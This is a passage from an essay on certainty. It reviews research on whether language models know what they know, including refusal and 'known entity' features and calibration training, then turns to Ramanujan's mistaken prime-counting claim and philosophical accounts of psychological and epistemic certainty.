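The average did better in six of the seven cases and nearly tied in the other. I wouldn't conclude much from this alone, because averaging many judges cancels out their individual mistakes, so a crowd might outdo even a judge with some self-knowledge. The comparison of pairs is better evidence, although it relies on one yes-or-no answer per question, which is a crude measure.

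So a model's claim that it can answer a question seems mostly to reflect how easy the question looks for language models in general. This needn't conflict with the results of Yax and colleagues, whose models also gave nearly useless percentages before training. A model can contain information about its own answers that its stated confidence leaves out. Moran and Whiting found some sign of this. A simple program that read the question and the model's reasoning, counting words such as "maybe" and "wait", predicted success better than the model's own judgment did on three of the six tests.

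### Can training add self-knowledge?

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers asked models a trivia question and, separately, whether they knew the answer. A model earned one point for a right answer and another if its "yes" or "no" matched whether it had answered correctly. They made many copies of the model with small random changes, scored them all, and moved the model towards the copies that did best.

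Before training, the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, claimed to know the answer to 58% of the questions it got right and 50% of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were 58% and 23%. Four other models improved to about the same level, roughly matching GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not had this training. The improvement carried over to a format not used in training, in which the models could reply "I don't know" instead of answering.

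A better sense of which trivia questions are hard for everyone could explain much of this, and Park and colleagues didn't check whether a trained model predicts its own results better than it predicts another model's. In their most relevant test, they taught the small model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then gave it the self-knowledge training on real trivia. Knowing which questions are generally hard should help little here, because no other model had learned these facts. The score for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.20 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate.

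I find this less convincing than it first appears. The model got 51.09% of the fictional questions right, so always replying "no" would have matched the result on the other 48.91%. The trained model's replies matched on 48.97%. Since its score was positive, it must have replied "yes" to fewer than 3% of the questions it got right, so the improvement comes from a very small share of "yes" replies. If the test included the questions from the first half, as an accuracy near 50% suggests, the model could also have separated those from the rest by recognising that it had seen them before. Park and colleagues meant the test to exclude familiarity, but it would not have excluded familiarity with the questions themselves.

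### Familiar names

Familiarity has a traceable effect inside some models. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) breaks the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 models down into thousands of "features", each active on only some inputs. Some features were active mainly on names the model had facts about, and others mainly on names it didn't. The film *12 Angry Men* activated the first kind, and the non-existent *20 Angry Men* activated the second. The same features also distinguished known from unknown basketball players, cities and songs.

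Ferrando and colleagues then artificially strengthened the features. When they strengthened an "unknown" feature, the smaller model declined to answer nearly every question in a set about unfamiliar names, and could decline one about a famous player. Strengthening a "known" feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

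1. Features that lead to a refusal, which they called "can't answer" features, are active by default when a user asks a question.
2. A name the model recognises, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

None of these steps requires the model to have the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a colleague of the researchers, the model declined to name one. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a better-known researcher, it named a famous paper that he had not written. The "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy's name even though the model lacked information about his papers, and suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline this request too.

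The default refusal comes from training, and not every model has one. According to *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), some models usually decline to describe people they don't recognise, while others always write a confident biography.

### Steering a model and explaining it

These experiments show what happens when researchers steer a model strongly with a feature. Che and Li (2026) point out in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that this doesn't show whether the model relies on the feature in ordinary use. They repeated the work on the smaller Gemma 2 model and confirmed that its features separate known names from unknown ones and that strong steering works. But the effect of the "unknown" feature almost disappeared when they kept the feature within the range it reaches on ordinary questions.

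| Change to the "unknown" feature | Rise in questions declined |
| --- | --- |
| Strong steering, from the name to the end of the question | 46 points |
| Same high level, at the name only | 12 points |
| High but natural level, at the name only | 1.5 points |

The last figure could easily be due to chance. In another test, Che and Li paired questions about known and unknown names. The model declined to answer questions about unknown names 28 points more often. Copying the feature's value from an unknown name to a known one reproduced only 12% of that gap, which is also too little to distinguish from zero.

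They also tested hundreds of pairs of names for the same thing, one common and one rare, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and BFP4F for a game. Models answer better when the question uses the common name, by 11 points in this test. Copying the model's whole internal state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of that advantage, while copying only the "known" feature recovered none.

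Familiarity may still matter through a broader pattern of activity. When Che and Li used the average difference in activity between known and unknown names instead of one feature, copying it reproduced 89% of the gap in a Llama model, but removing it closed only 7%. In Gemma, copying reproduced 27% and removal closed 61%. Different models evidently carry the information by different routes, some with backups. Che and Li didn't test Claude, where the Anthropic researchers had traced a group of features and noted that their interventions had to be unusually strong. It is still plausible that recognition suppresses refusal, but probably not through a single feature.

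Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a pattern in a language model that perfectly separated invented names from real ones but made words of refusal less likely. When asked for the capital of the imaginary Norlandia, the model was overwhelmingly likely to begin its answer by repeating part of the name.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this gap between detection and behaviour by measuring how strongly ten models favoured starting an answer over starting a reply such as "I don't know". When an answerable and an unanswerable question were paired at random, the preference for answering was stronger for the answerable one about 81% of the time. Even so, the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Parts of the network that promote an answer tended to act early, and parts that promote abstaining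 acted later, often too weakly to reverse the result. A small program that read the activity of these parts made the right choice 12 percentage points more often than the models did.

That is good evidence of unused information, but not of self-knowledge in the sense Moran and Whiting tested. The unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with a passage that lacked the answer. Any careful reader could notice this without knowing anything about their own abilities.

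### A machine signal and a felt certainty

People who had seen a pair of numbers before felt they could recall the answer to a new sum with the same numbers, much as Karpathy's name led the model to answer. But people who strongly feel they know an answer and can't recall it usually notice that it's missing, as Hart's participants did. A language model can always produce a next word, so unless training has given it a way to decline, it gives an answer even when it has none to retrieve, and that answer looks like any other.

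Consistency is a looser parallel between people and models. Yax and colleagues cite the experiments in which people's confidence followed their own shifted way of judging colours and tilts, and suggest that consistency may be the basis of metacognition in general. But consistency in people was measured as the chance of giving the same answer again, while in the models it was the concentration of one set of probabilities. People and models might also both rely on consistency without sharing a process, because neither can compare an answer directly with the truth and both always have their agreement with themselves as evidence.

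These experiments show that a network can contain an estimate of its own success, which is roughly what Burton supposed the brain's "hidden layer" produces. But his claim is about a sensation, and none of the experiments detects one. We don't need to know whether a model feels anything when its estimate is high to find out how far to trust the estimate. We only need to compare a record of its predictions with the results.

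Che and Li's objection also applies to the evidence from patients whose doctors made them feel certain with an electric current. The Geneva patient felt clarity only with the strongest currents. Like strong steering, this shows that stimulating that spot can produce the feeling, but not that the same spot produces certainty when someone remembers locking the door. In a model, researchers can copy a natural level of activity from one question to another and see what changes, but doctors can't do this with a brain.

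## Ramanujan's false theorem: whether feeling certain can justify a belief

Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who died in 1920 at 32, left thousands of results. Other mathematicians have since checked them, so there is an unusually long record of how often he was right. Burton told Lehrer that Ramanujan was one of his favourite examples of how misleading certainty can be. Ramanujan's notebook was full of theorems he was certain of, Burton said, but some turned out to be "dead wrong", and he "couldn't tell the difference" between these and the correct ones.

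The book that first inspired Ramanujan listed 6,165 theorems with hardly any proofs. In January 1913, when he was a clerk at the port of Madras with no degree, he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy that he had found a formula for the number of primes below any given number, "the error being negligible". A prime is a number, such as 7 or 13, that can be divided exactly only by 1 and itself. Hardy quotes the letter in an obituary, *Srinivasa Ramanujan*, and calls the work on primes Ramanujan's "one great failure".

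### The mistake about primes

Ramanujan claimed that, for numbers up to 100 million, his formula would generally give the exact number of primes and sometimes be off by 1 or 2. Hardy (1940), in *Ramanujan*, compared the formula's results with the known counts.

| Numbers up to | Primes | Error in the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 168 | +0.2 |
| 3 million | 216,816 | 0 |
| 10 million | 664,579 | +88 |
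| 100 million | 5,761,455 | +97 |

At 90 million the formula gives 228 primes too many. It is still very accurate, since an error of 97 in 5.8 million is less than 0.002%. Ramanujan was wrong about how accurate it was, which makes this a case of overprecision.

The number of primes follows a smooth curve plus an endless series of waves. Ramanujan found the curve but left out the waves. Each wave comes from a pair of complex numbers (numbers that involve the square root of −1) at which the zeta function equals zero. Berndt (1994), in *Ramanujan's Theory of Prime Numbers*, attributes some of Ramanujan's faulty reasoning to his assumption that all the function's zeros were real, or ordinary, numbers.

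The waves grow as the numbers get larger. For a count up to *x*, the height of the largest wave is roughly 2√*x* ÷ (14.1 × log *x*), using natural logarithms. That comes to 0.6 at 1,000 and 77 at 100 million. Ramanujan's letters give checks only at 50, 300 and 1,000, where his formula was off by at most 0.2. These checks were good evidence only for small numbers, and he could not have learned that from the checks themselves.

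### How often he was right

Burton's description suggests a fairly even mixture of right and wrong theorems. Bruce Berndt, who went through every entry in the notebooks, found far fewer mistakes. In an interview quoted in *Percentage of Ramanujan's conjectures that were proven correct* (2018), he puts the serious ones at "maybe five or ten" out of more than 3,000 results. He counted 3,254 entries, though he told the interviewer in Rao's *Prof. Bruce C. Berndt* that others might count differently, for instance by treating each example of a theorem as a separate result. With ten mistakes, about 99.7% of the entries would be right.

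The notebooks don't record how sure Ramanujan was of each entry. Hardy's collaborator J. E. Littlewood thought that Ramanujan stopped looking for a proof once "the total mixture of evidence and intuition gave him certainty". If so, he felt certain of most of the entries and was usually right about them. Nobody has a list of results he was unsure about, so we can't tell how well his certainty separated true results from false ones.

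Burton is right that Ramanujan's true and false results came from the same source. Hardy describes that source as a mixture of argument, intuition and generalising from examples that Ramanujan could not coherently explain. This changed after Ramanujan moved to Cambridge in 1914 and Hardy began to teach him. In the obituary, Hardy writes that "he knew when he had proved a theorem and when he had not". That is a narrower skill than sensing which unproved theorems are true, but it let him see where his certainty needed support.

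### Psychological and epistemic certainty

Philosophers would say that Ramanujan was psychologically but not epistemically certain of his claim about primes. People are psychologically certain of something when they are completely convinced that it is true. Epistemic certainty depends on their grounds for believing it. Klein (1998), in *Certainty*, requires a full warrant for the belief and no legitimate grounds for doubting it. Moon, in *Certainty*, gives the example of Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no good evidence for it. A person can also have the grounds without the conviction, as when a student follows a valid proof but doesn't trust it.

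Epistemic certainty has to be defined by how well a person's grounds support a belief. If it were defined as a belief that could not have been false, even a lucky guess at a true theorem would count as certain, because a true theorem could not have been false.

René Descartes looked for a way to tell by introspection which beliefs are certain. In the *Meditations* he finds that he can't doubt his own existence while he is thinking. He also says he is certain that he is a thinking thing because he perceives this clearly and distinctly. But a false belief might seem just as clear and distinct, as Ramanujan's claim may have seemed to him. Descartes replies that God exists and is not a deceiver. He relies on clear and distinct ideas to prove this, so critics have long accused him of arguing in a circle.

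Ludwig Wittgenstein argues in *On Certainty* that people can doubt some things only if they don't doubt others, as a door can turn only if its hinges stay put. A historian who doubts the date on a letter doesn't also doubt that the earth existed when someone wrote it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) objects that this seems to show only that people are psychologically unable to question their "hinges", which could still be false. It also argues more generally that someone who can't doubt a belief is only psychologically certain of it unless they have good reasons for being unable to doubt it. If they have such reasons, the reasons make the belief certain, and the inability to doubt it adds nothing.

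Philosophers recognised the gap between conviction and proof long before Burton. He adds an account of what causes conviction, and cases of people who can't doubt something they have no reason to believe. Practical Ethics' *On Knowing (or Not)*, a blog post about his book, describes a woman called Judy who is completely paralysed on her left side and sure that she isn't. Descartes had to imagine a powerful deceiver to make such errors conceivable, but doctors have since produced a groundless feeling of clarity with an electrode.

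According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes held that people should not adopt an attitude of certainty towards anything that is not entirely certain. If Burton is right that nobody can choose how certain to feel, people can't follow this rule directly. They can still choose what to check, what to say and how much to risk on a belief.

### From an unreliable cause to no justification

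Burton doesn't set out a formal argument that feeling certain never justifies a belief, but the reviewers who take him to have shown that certainty has nothing to do with being right seem to rely on something like this:

1. A brain process that people don't control produces the feeling of certainty.
2. This process sometimes makes people certain of things that are false.
3. A process that does this is unreliable.
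4. A feeling with an unreliable cause gives no reason to believe anything.
5. Therefore, feeling certain never justifies a belief.

The third step doesn't follow from the second, because a process such as thirst can sometimes be wrong and still be reliable.

In a simple version of reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it has produced mostly true beliefs. If the process has been right 90% of the time, the next belief has a 90% chance of being true. The believer doesn't have to know the process's record or be able to explain how it works, so Ramanujan's inability to say how he got his results doesn't count against them.

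A reliabilist has to decide which track record to use. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 3,000 results concerned the number of primes, and that all ten serious mistakes were among those 20.

| Results | Number | Wrong | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On primes | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| On everything else | 2,980 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 3,000 | 10 | 99.7% |

Ramanujan was justified in believing his claim about primes if we judge him by his whole record, but not if we judge him by his record on primes alone. Philosophers call the question of which record to use the generality problem, and they have no agreed solution. In practice, it seems sensible to use the narrower record when there is a known reason for the difference.

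Hardy did roughly this before he met Ramanujan. In his letter *Hardy to Ramanujan*, he warns that the theory of primes is "full of pitfalls" but sees no reason to doubt Ramanujan's results on continued fractions, in which each denominator contains a further fraction. Hardy thought primes were exceptional because nobody could be sure of the facts about them without a proof. In other areas, patterns in numerical examples were a better guide. Similarly, Koriat found that people's confidence is informative when the clues behind it are valid.

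Hardy also trusted a feeling. He could not prove three of Ramanujan's formulas for continued fractions, but he decided they must be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false. Other mathematicians later proved all three.

### How things seem

The American philosopher Michael Huemer holds that, even without a track record, a person has at least some justification for believing what seems true to them unless they also have a reason for doubt. Such a reason, which philosophers call a defeater, may count against the belief itself or show that its source is untrustworthy. For example, the lines in the Müller-Lyer drawing seem unequal, but measuring them with a ruler provides a defeater by showing that they are the same length.

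On Huemer's view, Ramanujan had some justification for his claim about primes until he learned about the complex zeros. The patient in Geneva is a harder case. While the current was on, he felt able to deal with many problems at once, so he would have had some justification for believing that he could. Critics find this too generous, but "some" justification can be very little, and other evidence can easily outweigh it. For example, a man who thinks that his dustbin controls the universe has strong evidence against this from his experience of other dustbins.

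Burton's theory traces every certainty to a process outside awareness, but that alone doesn't give people a defeater for all of them. Vision also depends on unconscious processing, and people don't stop trusting their eyes when they learn this. To defeat a particular certainty, someone would have to show that the process is likely to go wrong in that case. A witness who learns that a police officer's praise can inflate confidence has a defeater, and Ramanujan had one when Hardy told him about the pitfalls in the theory of primes.

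Reliabilists and Huemer disagree about Ramanujan, but neither view supports the conclusion that feeling certain never justifies a belief. A reliabilist would accept that conclusion only if the process behind the feeling were unreliable on every subject.

### Does the argument defeat itself?

Burton's argument rests on evidence that other people can examine, such as the Challenger students' questionnaires, rather than on how sure he feels, and it only has to be very probably right. This is the best reply to the objection that, if no certainty is trustworthy, readers seem to have no reason to trust his. In the Salon extract, Burton denies that all ideas are equal and says that science has the tools of probability, which are "enough".

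Someone still has to read the questionnaires and decide whether two accounts differ, and that decision comes with its own feeling of being right. Public tests still involve such feelings, but they let several people check the same accounts. If three readers each misjudge 10% of the accounts, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three misjudge a given account is only 0.1%.

This reply suits the moderate reading of Burton better than the strong one. The strong reading can allow that the readers' judgments may be accurate even if their feelings about them carry no information. On that view, a reader who feels that something is wrong with a judgment has no more reason to recheck it than any other. Scientists constantly use such feelings to decide what to recheck, so the strong reading makes much of their practice hard to justify, including the practice that produced Burton's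 evidence.

A highly probable claim can also be false, and Burton's position allows for this. Carl Friedrich Gauss and other mathematicians thought it highly probable that a simpler formula always gives too many primes, at least for large numbers, and every count that anyone had made agreed. In 1912 Littlewood proved that the formula gives too few primes infinitely often, although Hardy doubted that anyone would ever find an example. Gauss was wrong even though he had been as cautious as Burton could wish.

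### Is certainty biologically impossible?

Burton's statement that certainty is "not biologically possible" is false if he means psychological certainty. His extract in Salon opens with "Certainty is everywhere" and goes on to complain about people who are completely convinced, so he must mean something closer to epistemic certainty, a guarantee of being right.

Such guarantees may well be very rare, but the main reason is a regress rather than biology. If a person's evidence guarantees a belief, the belief is completely certain only if the evidence is too, which requires further evidence, and so on without end. A computer or an angel would face the same regress. Burton would also have to explain Descartes's example as an exception, since a person with a badly damaged brain who thinks "I exist" is still right.

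Biology does show how a person can fail to notice that a guarantee is missing. This claim is more modest than Burton's, and his evidence supports it well.

### "I believe" and "I know"

Burton recommends replacing "know" with "believe" as a constant reminder of the limits of knowledge. He suggests that a physician with an untested hunch should say, "I believe there's an effect despite the lack of evidence." Scientists should say, "I believe that evolution is correct because of the overwhelming evidence." The two claims differ greatly in strength, but because both use "believe," readers can tell them apart only by what each speaker says about the evidence.

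Harriet Hall, who otherwise praises the book in her review for Science-Based Medicine, disagrees with this advice. She thinks "believe" sounds too much like faith, and she also dislikes "know" because nobody can know anything absolutely. She prefers to say that scientists provisionally accept evolution, since the evidence is so strong that rejecting the theory would be perverse. Hall and Burton agree that the evidence is strong and that new evidence could change the conclusion. Hall's wording is better for evolution because it conveys both points, but it would be clumsy in conversation.

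Both of them assume that people who say they "know" something are claiming absolute certainty. Many philosophers now allow that people can know things on grounds that leave some room for error. A woman who says she knows where she parked her car isn't denying that someone could have stolen it. If that is what "know" ordinarily means, people can keep using it for well-supported claims.

A recent announcement shows why having both words is useful. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the same complex zeros that Ramanujan left out. It limits how far estimates of the number of primes can stray. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge wrote that he believed he had discovered a proof, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, remarked that the word "believe" was "doing some lifting", though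 less than it would have done a few years earlier. Alpöge had already written the proof in Lean, a computer language in which a program checks every step.

The next day, two organisations that work on Lean endorsed the proof, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Mathematicians can now say that they know the hypothesis is true. Under Burton's rule they would have to go on saying "believe", and the word would no longer distinguish a claim awaiting its checks from one that has passed them. (The proof doesn't rescue Ramanujan. It limits the waves, but they still grow.)

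A percentage would often be more useful than either verb, if the speaker has had enough feedback to calibrate it. Burton reports that saying "I believe" reminds him of his limits, but he offers no evidence that it makes people less overconfident. General warnings about overconfidence didn't help Gigerenzer's students.

He also suggests treating any idea that people haven't tested, or can't test, as a "personal vision". He compares such ideas to *Hamlet*, which is neither right nor wrong. But an untested idea can still be right or wrong. Ramanujan's results on continued fractions were already correct when he wrote to Hardy, though they were untested.

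### Moral certainty

Descartes used "moral certainty" to mean certainty that is good enough to guide ordinary conduct, even though the belief could conceivably be false. This is close to what Burton thinks people can have, and it is enough for most decisions.

Certainty about right and wrong is harder to assess, because people have no agreed way to test moral judgments. A reliabilist would want to know how often such judgments are correct when people feel sure of them, but nobody can work that out without first agreeing on the correct answers. So nobody can show that moral certainty is reliable or measure how unreliable it is.

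Moral certainty can be partly checked. If a person is certain that the death penalty is right because it deters murder, researchers can study whether it does. If someone judges the same act differently when only the wording changes, at least one of those judgments must be wrong. Moral certainty may also reflect more than an estimate of correctness. *Epistemic Feelings* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2020) describes a review suggesting that feelings of truth and control combine with moral feelings to motivate moral judgments. Strong anger at an act might therefore make a person surer that it is wrong.

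Practical Ethics recommends listening to people who disagree, because their opinions come from separate mental processes. This is good advice if those people have had different experiences. In a society where nearly every free person accepted slavery, asking the neighbours would only have made someone surer that it was right, just as someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia becomes surer after asking friends who make the same mistake.

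Burton himself relies on a moral principle that no experiment can show to be correct. He wants science to follow the rule "above all, do no harm", and he compares telling religious people that there is no soul to taking away a placebo that helps a patient. By his own standard, this rule is a personal vision. On Huemer's view, the fact that needless harm seems wrong already gives people some justification for avoiding it. If such impressions gave no justification without an outside test, Burton would have no more reason to recommend avoiding harm than causing it.
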